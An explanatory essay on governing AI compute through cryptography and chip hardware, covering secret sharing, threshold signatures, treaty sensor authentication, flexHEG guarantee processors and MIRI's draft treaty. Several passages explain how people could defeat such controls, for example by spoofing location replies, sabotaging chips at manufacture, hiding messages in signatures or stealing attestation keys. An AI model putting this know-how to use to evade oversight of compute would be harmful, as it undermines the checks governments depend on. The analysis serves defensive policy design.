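Location checks require less trust than controls that can disable a chip, because they only reveal where it is. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software that lets customers monitor their chips, including their approximate location. The company said the software could not switch anything off.

One method uses the time that a reply takes. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must go there and back, so:

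maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × delay in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China. The true limit is tighter, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light.

The method cannot prove that a chip is in the wrong place. A slow reply might be caused by a distant chip, a busy network or an owner deliberately delaying it. A chip that stops replying might be in a smuggler's warehouse or broken. Someone who extracted the secret key could keep a cheap computer near the server to answer on the chip's behalf. The method is useful for clearing honest owners, but inspectors would still have to look for the chips that fail it.

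Because Nvidia's software is optional, owners of smuggled chips can decline to install it. A compulsory version would catch more smuggling, but it would also strengthen the Chinese regulator's complaint. If one government and one company ran the servers, they would know where every rival's chips were, which could be valuable to military planners.

### Errors and captures that nobody records

Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false signals caused by its own equipment. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater's inquiry that such signals might occur two or three times a year. If that rate had held since the Cheyenne Mountain complex opened in 1966, about 30 to 40 would have gone unrecorded. The June incidents became known because bomber crews started their engines, but a false signal that a duty officer dismissed after phoning a colleague would have left no record.

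Governments also decide what outsiders learn about the errors they do record. Hart and Goldwater wrote a classified version of their report as well as the public one. Petrov's story became widely known only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments could not hide the Patriot shootdowns because people died, but they would not have convened a board of inquiry if a crew had held its fire against a misidentified aircraft.

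These gaps make it hard to say whether human review works well. The two American alarms and Petrov's are famous because people caught the error, and the Patriot cases because people did not, so the cases are not a fair sample, even combined. An inspectorate could collect better evidence by counting every false signal from the first day, including those that staff correct within seconds, and by protecting people who report their own mistakes.

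Counting would help much less with capture. A faulty chip that writes random 2s soon attracts attention. But if a captured maker altered chips to ignore stop orders, they would still pass every routine check of temperature, speed and location, and the records would list them as fault-free until someone ordered them to stop.

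## Technical methods for sharing keys and trusting monitoring data

Cryptography can prevent an official from issuing an order alone and make monitoring records very hard to forge, but it cannot expose a chipmaker whose chips secretly ignore stop orders. Engineers developed several of these methods for nuclear weapons and for the treaties that limit them.

### Signatures

A digital signature is a number that a signer computes from a message and a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. If someone changes even one digit of the message, the check fails. In the invented case, every chip would store the keyholders' public keys and carry out an order only if it came with valid signatures.

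Older methods gave the sender and the receiver the same secret key. Only people with that key could check a message, and any of them could have forged it. If the five states and the chips all shared one secret key, state A could forge an order and blame state B. *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups* (Chaum, 1982) calls public-key signatures much more useful because people without a secret key can check them.

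A digital signature is trustworthy only while the private key stays secret. In *Authentication Without Secrets*, Pierson and Robertson (2015) call systems that depend on secret keys "brittle", because a thief who copies the key can sign anything and the signature will pass every check. The danger is greatest when an adversary can handle the equipment during manufacture. Pierson and Robertson found ways to do without secret keys for certain applications, but these require much more data processing.

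The five states could each sign an order separately, and the chip could count the signatures. The signatures would show who had approved the order. But every chip would have to store the list of keyholders, so replacing one keyholder would require updating every chip. If the states instead held a single key jointly, they could change keyholders without updating the chips.

### Splitting a key into shares

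*How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir, shows how to divide a key. Small numbers are enough to illustrate his method, using arithmetic modulo 11, which replaces each number with its remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2 and −8 becomes 3.

Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line y = 7 + 3x. Each person receives one point on the line:

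- at x = 1, y is 10, so the first share is (1, 10);
- at x = 2, y is 13, or 2 modulo 11, so the second share is (2, 2);
- at x = 3, y is 16, or 5 modulo 11, so the third share is (3, 5).

The secret is the value of y at x = 0, a point that nobody receives. The first two people can find it from their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2, y changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

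A person with only the share (1, 10) knows that the secret and the slope add up to 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share rules out none of them, no matter how much computing power the person has. Real systems use far larger numbers, and for a k-of-n rule the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine.

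Tompa and Woll showed in *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters* that Shamir's scheme is not secure against dishonest shareholders. Suppose the second person submits (2, 5) instead of (2, 2). The slope then appears to be −5, or 6, and the secret 4. The honest person gets the wrong key, but the cheat knows that the submitted share was 3 too high and can add 3 to the result to get the correct key, 7. Tompa and Woll fixed this with a small change to the scheme.

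The dealer is another weak point, since whoever picks the secret knows it. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, noted that international projects usually have no one whom all sides would trust with that job. In their solution, each participant privately enters a random number into the lock, and the secret is the sum. If states A, B and C enter 4, 9 and 5, the sum is 18, or 7 modulo 11. All three must then take part to recover the secret, unless each state divides its number between the other two. A, for example, can give 6 to B and 9 to C, which add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11, A's number. If B and C do the same with their numbers, any two states can reconstruct the third's number and recover the secret without a dealer.

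Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, argued in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990) that simply counting shares was often too crude. His example was a treaty that requires two members of a Russian team and two of an American team to approve an action. If each team had three members and any four of the six could approve, the three Americans would need to bribe only one Russian. Simmons's scheme divides the key into national compartments, so two Russians must agree however many Americans do. Drafters worried about an alliance among some of the five keyholding states could require approval from states both inside and outside it.

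### Signing without putting the key together

Shamir imagined a company that needs three executives' cards to sign a cheque. The signing device combines the shares into a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. He pointed out that the device stores no secret, so it doesn't need protection from inspection. It would still need protection from alteration, because a doctored device could keep the key after its first use and let its owner sign alone.

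Threshold signatures remove this danger because each keyholder uses their share to compute part of the signature, and nobody ever assembles the key. In the example, the first two people recovered the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. In some signature schemes, the main step multiplies the key by a number that depends on the message. If that number is 4, a signer with the whole key would get 7 × 4 = 28, or 6 modulo 11.

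The two people can reach the same result by working separately and adding their answers. The first computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11. The second computes −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3, and the sum is 6. Each person adds a fresh random number to their answer before publishing it, because otherwise anyone could use the answer to work out their share. The finished signature includes the total of the random numbers in disguised form, so that a chip can account for them when it checks the signature.

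The chip needs only one public key and cannot distinguish a threshold signature from an ordinary one. In many of these schemes, the signature shows that enough keyholders took part but not which ones. This anonymity would protect officials who fear retaliation, but also those who took bribes. If a treaty requires both a single public key and a record of who signed, the system would have to log each keyholder's contribution.

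Neither method makes it easy to remove a keyholder. If membership rotates every two years, former keyholders may have kept copies of their shares. The current holders can jointly move to a new line with the same secret, such as 7 + 5x, whose shares are (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). Someone who combines the old share (1, 10) with the new share (2, 6) gets 3, the wrong key. Changing the line each term therefore stops an attacker who bribes one person per term. But two people who kept old shares can still recover 7, so after enough turnover the only safe option is to change the key and the public key in every chip.

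### A sensor on a rival's territory

Even honest keyholders need evidence they can trust. In the early 1970s, Sandia was designing seismic stations to be placed in boreholes on Soviet soil to check compliance with a proposed nuclear test ban. Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the two countries had conflicting requirements. The Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read everything the station sent, because otherwise the Americans could have used it to transmit other information. The United States had to know that the Soviets had not forged the readings.

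Military practice at the time was to encrypt the whole message, which the host could not accept. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in which the station sent its readings openly, followed by a short encrypted code computed from the entire message. The Soviet side received the key to each code only after the transmission, so it had to trust the Americans until it could check that the code hid nothing.

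Public-key cryptography removed the wait. The station would hold a private key and destroy it if anyone tampered with the package. The Soviet Union would have the key for reading and checking messages, and could even hold each one back long enough to inspect it.

However, the Americans had installed the private key, so they could forge readings. If the station recorded an illegal test, Soviet diplomats could call the record an American fabrication, and the Americans could not prove otherwise. This was a serious problem if the United States wanted to persuade the United Nations, though not if it meant only to leave the treaty.

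Sandia's solution gave the host, the monitoring state and at least one arbiter their own equipment and private keys. The data passed through each party's device in turn, and every party held the keys needed to check the results. A forger would need every party's cooperation. If all the others conspired against the monitoring state, it would still know which readings were genuine, but it could not convince outsiders.

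The designers had also considered a single key made from everyone's contributions, like the sum in the earlier example. The logic was sound, but they dropped the idea because it was hard in practice to establish trust in the equipment. With separate devices, each party had to trust only the part it had built. One country supplied and maintained UNSCOM's camera relays, so the other parties had no such protection.

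Simmons overstated the case when he wrote, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, that "a complete technical solution is in hand". The paper assumes that a working sensor system already exists, and it considers only attacks on the data, such as forgery and retransmission. Signing data does not correct errors in measurement. If state C runs a second power cable around the electricity meter, the meter will put a valid signature on a reading that is too low.

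Later systems kept much of this approach. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes Sandia sensors that sign all data at the source and number every message, so that nobody can resend an old reading as new. Their enclosures destroy the private key if they detect tampering. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a related device that lets the host review data and remove sensitive parts before passing it on, without making the inspectors doubt the rest. An AI developer would probably want the same right for logs that could reveal how it trains its models.

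*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for the test-ban network. These methods let many member states check a reading without being able to forge one. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* says that stations must authenticate their data to be certified. But signing data at the station does not guarantee its delivery. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the central data centre as a potential single point of failure.

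Inspectors also need to know whether someone has altered the equipment itself. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* describes research there that uses differential fuzz testing, which feeds a device many unusual inputs and looks for differences in how it behaves. This could expose altered software but would probably miss an extra antenna that had no connection to the sensor's circuits.

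### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also found that a signature could itself carry secret information. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Signed messages from the silos would have shown the Soviet side only whether a missile was present.

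Many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for the same message, so a device can hide information in its choice of signature. If there are two, the device can use the first to mean "no" and the second to mean "yes", and a confederate who knows the code can read the answer. The host sees only a harmless message with a valid signature. Ten such choices are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, since ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 combinations. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that an attacker could have used the silo locations to plan a first strike.

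The history is less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs (2018) notes that Simmons wrote his account about 20 years later from old notes he no longer fully understood, and that one reader doubted that the plan concerned Minuteman missiles. The NSA reportedly accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it was easy to prevent. According to Simmons, the government abandoned the plan because of its cost.

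*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gave working methods for hiding a message in two published signature schemes. The hidden message could be as long as the open one. Another researcher soon broke one of the schemes, which ruled out that version but not the general idea.

Chips that sign logs of their own use would raise the same problem. A captured manufacturer could design them to leak a developer's secrets in signatures that pass every check. Anderson and colleagues warn that hidden channels can also leak cryptographic keys, so a chip might gradually give its maker the private key that proves its logs are genuine. Drafters can reduce the risk by choosing a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. A chip could still leak information through the timing of its messages, but the host can disrupt this by releasing them on a fixed schedule.

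### Two people, and a lock on the weapon

Nuclear forces use simpler forms of shared control. The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present at many stages of nuclear weapons work. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, it is meant to stop a person acting alone from making a mistake or carrying out an unauthorised procedure. In American missile silos, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

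The two-person rule stops a single disturbed or bribed officer, but not two who conspire or who obey a false order in good faith. The second officer may also shirk in the way Sagan described.

A permissive action link is a lock inside or attached to a weapon that prevents its use without the right code. President Kennedy wanted such locks on American weapons in Europe. An email reproduced in Karn's *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997) dates Kennedy's memorandum about them to 6 June 1962. Simmons led the Sandia group that built the first one. In Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*, he says the aim was to separate possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it.

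A permit system for AI chips would have the same aim, since a country could own the chips without being free to use them for a prohibited training run. The lock protects against thieves and disobedient soldiers, but not against someone who has the code, including a lawful leader who has no good reason to use it.

People who fear being locked out of a system may also weaken its lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Even if Blair was wrong, operators who think delay is a greater danger than unauthorised use have a motive to choose an easy code, and an inspectorate should expect data centre staff to have the same motive.

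Simmons never found a way to lock weapons again after a president had released them. He wanted a way to regain control of unused weapons partway through a war, and he studied codes that would release some weapons but not others. A chip with an expiring permit locks again automatically, but this has the drawbacks of any system that locks when permission lapses.

### The internet's key ceremonies

The best-known civilian example of shared control is in the internet's domain name system, which turns names into the numerical addresses computers use. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that nobody has altered the entries in the root zone, the top level of this system. Those signatures depend on one master key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after the key.

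Copies of the key are stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven outside volunteers from the internet community, and staff cannot normally activate a device without at least three of them. The volunteers hold the keys to on-site deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the device. Another seven people hold parts of a key for recovering the backups, and recovery requires five of them.

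The ceremonies normally take place four times a year, and each produces the signatures the system needs for the following months. Participants follow a published script in front of auditors and witnesses, and the public can watch online. Three corrupt volunteers would still have to get past the staff who control the doors and safes while cameras recorded them.

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff could not open one of the safes. A locksmith drilled it open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. Internet users noticed nothing because the existing signatures were valid for weeks more. If AI chips needed monthly permits and the keyholders met on the last day of the month, the same delay would shut down every cluster for four days.

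The pandemic forced a larger compromise two months later. Volunteers could not travel, so several mailed their deposit-box keys to the staff, who carried out the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, to avoid another meeting. This kept the system running, but for that ceremony the staff held keys that the volunteers were supposed to keep from them. An attacker might find it easier to create such an emergency than to bribe three volunteers.

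This arrangement differs from what a treaty would need in two ways. The volunteers approve routine technical data that outsiders can check, whereas treaty keyholders might have to judge secret evidence against one of their own governments. Both sites are also in the United States, so having two protects the key against fire or earthquake but not against an American court order. Five rival states would want the devices spread across several countries.

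### Computers that rivals govern together

Keyholders may also want to share control of the computer that scores the clusters. Chaum's 1982 thesis proposed a "vault", a small sealed computer that erases its contents if anyone tries to open it. All the parties could inspect the vault before it was sealed, and a group of trustees could restore it after damage. A network of vaults would record the trustees' security decisions and give notice before the trustees could misuse their power. One of his examples was the IAEA, which must keep its members' information secret.

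He suggested two ways to build a vault that mutually suspicious groups could trust. Each group could supply one part, because it would need to trust only its own. Alternatively, the groups could pick the parts at random, in public, from a large store of equivalent ones.

Random selection works best if inspectors also take apart some of the spare parts. If a supplier has doctored one part in 20, inspectors who examine 60 random parts have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one bad one, and will catch the supplier if they recognise it. If the supplier has doctored only one in 1,000, the chance falls to 6 per cent. However, the supplier also gains less from doctoring so few parts, unless it can control where they go.

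Modern processors offer a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. Attestation lets the machine prove to a distant party that it has such an area and which program is running inside. An inspectorate could use attestation to check that a data centre was running the approved monitoring program. Proposals for flexHEG processors, which would apply rules to AI chips, also depend on it.

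*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft system built on this hardware for organisations that do not trust one another. Operators, such as a cloud company, run the machines, and a consortium of members governs the service under a constitution it can customise. The operators cannot read the protected data or secretly change the program. The system records changes in a ledger that it signs at regular intervals, and it can issue receipts that prove to a third party that a transaction took place. Microsoft already uses it in commercial services.

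In the invented case, the five states could be the members, each hosting one machine. The service keeps running if two of the five machines fail, so three states would have to shut theirs down to stop it. But Howard and colleagues assume that operators will not deliberately attack the service's availability, and a government under investigation might order its operator to do so.

They also acknowledge having to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Their paper concentrates on Intel's SGX, which attackers have broken. In 2018 researchers announced an attack called Foreshadow, which could extract the secret key that SGX used for attestation, and Intel issued fixes. In 2025 another team extracted such a key with a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. Intel says SGX was never meant to resist attackers with that kind of physical access. But a state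 that hosts a data centre has that access, and it could use a stolen attestation key to claim to run the approved program while running something else.

### Bribes, bad suppliers, false data and lost keys

The table applies four tests to each method. The first column assumes that attackers leave the equipment alone.

| Method | Bribed keyholders | Compromised supplier | False input data | Lost keys |
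|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures, k of n | k can issue an order | Can steal private keys or make chips ignore the check | Signers approve it in good faith | Works until fewer than k keys remain |
| Secret sharing, k of n | k can recover the key | The device that combines the shares can keep the key | Same | Works until fewer than k shares remain |
| Threshold signatures, k of n | k can sign | Must reach the devices of k keyholders | Same | Works until fewer than k shares remain |
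| Sandia's chained authentication | Every party must collude to forge data undetected | Each party relies on its own equipment | The sensor signs a wrong reading | Proof to outsiders weakens until the party installs a new key |
| Two-person rule | Two are enough | No protection | Both obey a false order | The crew needs spare keys |
| Permissive action link | Anyone with the code can unlock the weapon | Could build in a bypass | The lock cannot judge the order | The weapon stays locked |
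| Root-zone ceremony | Three volunteers and the site staff | Could weaken the key devices | Outsiders can check the routine data | Backups and a second site |
| Confidential Consortium Framework | Depends on the members' constitution | Could fake attestation | The program processes it correctly | Members can restart the service from one copy of the ledger |

Almost every method fails when its input data are false, and only an independent check, such as a site visit, can correct the data. Once a check finds a wrong figure, signatures show which device supplied it and prevent the device's owner from denying it.

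Threshold signatures protect against a bad supplier only if the states buy their key-storage devices from different makers. Buying from different makers is much harder for the AI chips themselves, because so few companies make them.

Protecting against lost keys conflicts with protecting against bribery. Each backup makes a loss less harmful but gives a thief another target. A keyholder can also block an order without openly refusing it, by pretending to have lost a key. A treaty could discourage this by requiring keyholders to sign a harmless test message each month. A keyholder who signed on Monday and reported a loss on Thursday, just after an alarm in an ally's cluster, would at least have to explain the timing.

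Even if no key has been stolen and no device tampered with, a valid signature proves only who approved an order, or that enough keyholders did, and not that the order was wise or that the signers acted freely. Banks and alarm companies sometimes issue duress codes, which appear to work normally but silently call for help. A keyholder could have one too, but an attacker who demanded a stop order would soon see whether the cluster stopped. A compulsory two-day delay between signing and action, during which signers could withdraw their approval, would give a threatened official's government a chance to notice and respond, but it would also give a developer two more days to finish a prohibited training run.

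## Proposals for controlling enforcement in an AI agreement

The most detailed plan for enforcing an AI agreement through signatures is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple devised the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. The study's overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read, encrypt and sign the data that passes through. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

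To enforce a cap, the chips must measure the size of a training run even though thousands of them share the work. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each guarantee processor count its own chip's operations and attach a list of counts, one per chip, to any data it sends. Suppose chip X does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip Y, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a running total, X would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list identifies 2,000 of those 3,000 operations as X's own, so X reports the correct total of 3,000.

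A developer could try to hide the size of a run by feeding one run's results into another as if they were ordinary data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had vouched for them or they were several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ would require chaining ten runs, which would take more than two years.

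Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, compares two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report. A company could prove that none of its runs exceeded the cap without revealing how it trains its models. It could also refuse, but other states would notice and could retaliate, probably by abandoning the limits themselves.

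In a ruleset-based agreement, the guarantee processor blocks any computation that breaks the rules. No state can leave such an agreement quickly, because no state can rewrite the rules on its chips by itself. A state could go back to making chips without guarantee processors, but the others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie think a mature ruleset might let most chips go untracked.

Such a ruleset is difficult to write because the guarantee processor has to assess a computation from technical information, whereas misuse often depends on what somebody does with the result. Developers can also look for gaps, for example by training several networks that each stay under the cap and sending each question to the network that handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large network, and suggest that regulators look for many similar training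 runs happening at the same time.

### Who signs the rules

In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement in which a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign each new ruleset. A ruleset expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the chip locks if its owner has not installed a new one by then. If the approvers cannot all agree on a new ruleset, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

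Unanimity makes abusive rules hard to impose, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Smaller states might share one approver's key, which would give them a say but require them to agree among themselves every three months.

The alternative is to let k of n votes change the rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states could then combine against a major state, for instance by slowing a type of chip that only its companies use. They write that a state could block new rules alone if it held n − k votes, but it would need n − k + 1, so a government that used their figure to negotiate for votes would end up one short of a veto. For example, if three of five votes are required, a state with two votes leaves the others with three, which is enough to pass a rule. If all n votes are required, their formula gives zero, but a state needs one vote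 to block a rule.

Rulesets need to expire because an owner controls what reaches the chip. In the hypothetical case, an operator can block a stop order by cutting the cable before it arrives, but has no way to forge a signed renewal. Petrie and colleagues therefore call an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

Letting licences expire is a slow way to stop a training run. If licences last 90 days and a six-week run starts at a random point in that period, the run has a 53 per cent chance of finishing before the licence expires. Weekly licences would expire before any such run finished, but they would also give the approvers 52 occasions a year to disagree. Data centres cut off from the internet for security could still receive frequent licences through a data diode, a link that carries information only one way.

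### One state refuses to sign

Suppose the five states use this arrangement and their ruleset expires on 31 March. Developers have learned to get the same capability from a third of the computation, so the inspectorate proposes a lower cap. States A, B, C and E sign the new ruleset, but State D says it will sign only if its companies can keep the old cap.

If the treaty has no procedure for extensions, all 10,000 clusters stop on 1 April, including D's. The threat is still credible if D hosts only 200 of them, because D loses much less than the others. The situation is worse if D has secretly found a way around the guarantee processors, because its clusters then keep running while everyone else's are locked, a danger that Aarne and Petrie point out.

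If one signature is enough for an extension, state A can sign and every cluster continues under the old cap. A lockdown then requires all five states to refuse. But D now has a better option than refusing, which is to sign the new ruleset in public and secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Chips running on the extension cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

If an extension requires three of the five to agree, A, B and C can keep the clusters running until the end of June. D alone cannot shut them down or secretly extend the old rules. But D still gets more than it asked for, because everyone's companies keep the old cap for another three months and D can refuse again in June.

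The table uses the earlier assumption that each state has an independent 0.1 chance of being captured.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Result if D alone refuses the new rules | Refusals needed for a lockdown | Chance that captured states can force a lockdown | Chance that they can secretly extend the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extension possible | All clusters stop | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
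| One of five | Old cap continues | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| Three of five | Old cap continues | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |

The majority extension is the best of the three unless the states would rather risk a shutdown than live with outdated rules, as some might. Aarne and Petrie mention the view that AI development should go ahead only with the consent of every major power, and on that view a lockdown serves the treaty's purpose. None of the extension rules makes it easier to lower the cap, since captured states can block a new ruleset with probability 0.41 whichever rule applies.

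Aarne and Petrie suggest other defences against double-signing. Chips could report which ruleset they are running and block any return to an earlier one. However, a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not produce two conflicting rulesets. They leave the details of that design to further research.

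### Licences from any one state

Chips could also need an operating licence, a signed permit for a particular device. Whoever issues these licences could withhold them to punish a company or a country. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so all of them would have to withhold licences to disable a user. With five states, each with the same 0.1 chance of capture, the chance that captured states could cut off an innocent user is 0.00001.

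But state C would license its own clusters whatever they were doing. The arrangement protects users from persecution, but for the same reason it cannot enforce a cap against any state that issues licences. Ignoring C's licences for clusters on its own territory would help only a little if any of the other four states could still license them, because the chance that at least one of those four is captured is 0.34. This kind of licence therefore makes sense only as a safeguard alongside a ruleset that enforces the cap.

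### Processors from rival blocs

A government may refuse hardware that a rival could switch off, as China's reaction to the H20 chip suggests. If two blocs could not agree on a design, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not collude.

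The two processors act as a 2-of-2 rule, so either bloc could lock the devices by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An accidental fault in either processor would do the same. If each processor had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, about 2 per cent of the chips would lock that year. Both blocs would also have to trust the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They guess that the extra hardware might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

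Each bloc could also build the enclosures that hold the other's chips, which would give each a motive to make the enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because a bloc that built the licensing mechanism for its rival's chips could hide in it a way to restrict them.

### Computation that is always allowed

A baseline ruleset would limit the damage from a lockdown. When a chip's ruleset expired, the chip would fall back to a short list of permitted uses instead of stopping. Small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything. Larger ones could run specific programs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as an AI model judged safe. A hospital that used an approved model would see little disruption.

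A more generous baseline reduces the power a state gains over everyone else by refusing to sign, and Aarne and Petrie compare such a baseline to a bill of rights. But the approvers could not force owners to install repairs to the baseline, so a loophole might stay open for as long as the chips lasted. An approved model might also prove dangerous years later. Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of flexHEG to lack a baseline because it would be hard to get right. They also doubt that major states would accept a baseline that shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

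### Whether it is safer only to verify

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset, if verification is enough to address the risks. It would also be less open to abuse, because it gives governments no new way to restrict anyone. Their main worry about rulesets is a failure that affects only one side. A state might find a software flaw that frees all its chips at once, then withhold its signature so that the others could not change the rules that still bound them. In a verification-based agreement, the others could abandon their limits once they discovered the breach.

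They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Cooperation is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state has no reason to cheat if:

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here U is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and d at 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.74. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.6 if verification exposes cheating quickly, and 0.85 if a state has escaped a ruleset that still binds its rival. Cheating would then be worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.15 in the second.

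The paper makes a small mistake when it says that cooperation is safe for any value of p if d is greater than 1/U. Its own inequality gives d greater than 1 − 1/U. With U at 1.5, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed one third, not two thirds, so cooperation is easier to sustain than the paper suggests. However, the paper also makes cooperation look easier than it is by treating losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, cheating would become the better choice once p passed 0.68.

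The model also assumes that the other side responds once it detects cheating, but governments have often failed to respond. The IAEA's Board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. The Board declared Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Council until September 2026. A six-week training run would finish long before such a delay ended. If the violator is a company whose government ignores the violation, a ruleset would stop the run without waiting for a vote.

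An agreement that relied on verification alone would also collapse more suddenly, because every state would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use. Aarne and Petrie accept that a ruleset would be more stable if a state could gain a decisive lead by breaking the rules for a few hours, but in April 2025 they did not find that scenario particularly plausible.

If a state had to open each enclosure by hand to defeat the hardware, it would gain an advantage slowly and others might notice. But the fear of a one-sided failure would be justified if one software flaw could unlock a million chips overnight. Nobody can rule out such a flaw in a new design, which is a good reason to use the first generation of flexHEG chips only for verification and add enforcement after years of attempts to break them.

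Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise in which owners voluntarily lock their own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, with a commitment that they cannot undo early and that others can verify. States A and B could take turns, each locking 500 clusters for six months after seeing the other do the same. This would leave no shared key to capture or third party to bribe. If renewals were due well before the old commitments ended, a refusal to renew would give the other side some warning. But either state could still let its commitments lapse, and a state that never made any would face no limits on what it trained.

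### MIRI's draft treaty

Hardware cannot determine what the cap should be or whether inspectors should visit a suspicious building. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* covers such decisions. It is an illustrative draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be at a declared and monitored site.

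Article III of the draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Each member has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year. A 15-member Executive Council approves inspections and oversees the staff. It consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected for two years. A Director-General runs the technical divisions, which track chips, check how owners use them, control research and collect information from governments and whistleblowers.

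No member of this council has a veto. This removes the main cause of the Security Council's paralysis but makes elected members more valuable to a briber. With 15 equal votes and majority rule, each member has 6.7 per cent of the voting power on the Shapley-Shubik index, more than 30 times an elected member's share on the Security Council. The studies of aid to Security Council members found extra money going to countries with far less power than that.

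The draft also lets a minority stop the council from meeting. A quorum is two thirds of the members, or ten, so six can prevent any decision by staying away, whereas eight would have to vote no to defeat a proposal at a full meeting. Two permanent members and four allies could therefore block a vote they expected to lose. The draft does not bar an accused state from voting on an inspection of its own sites.

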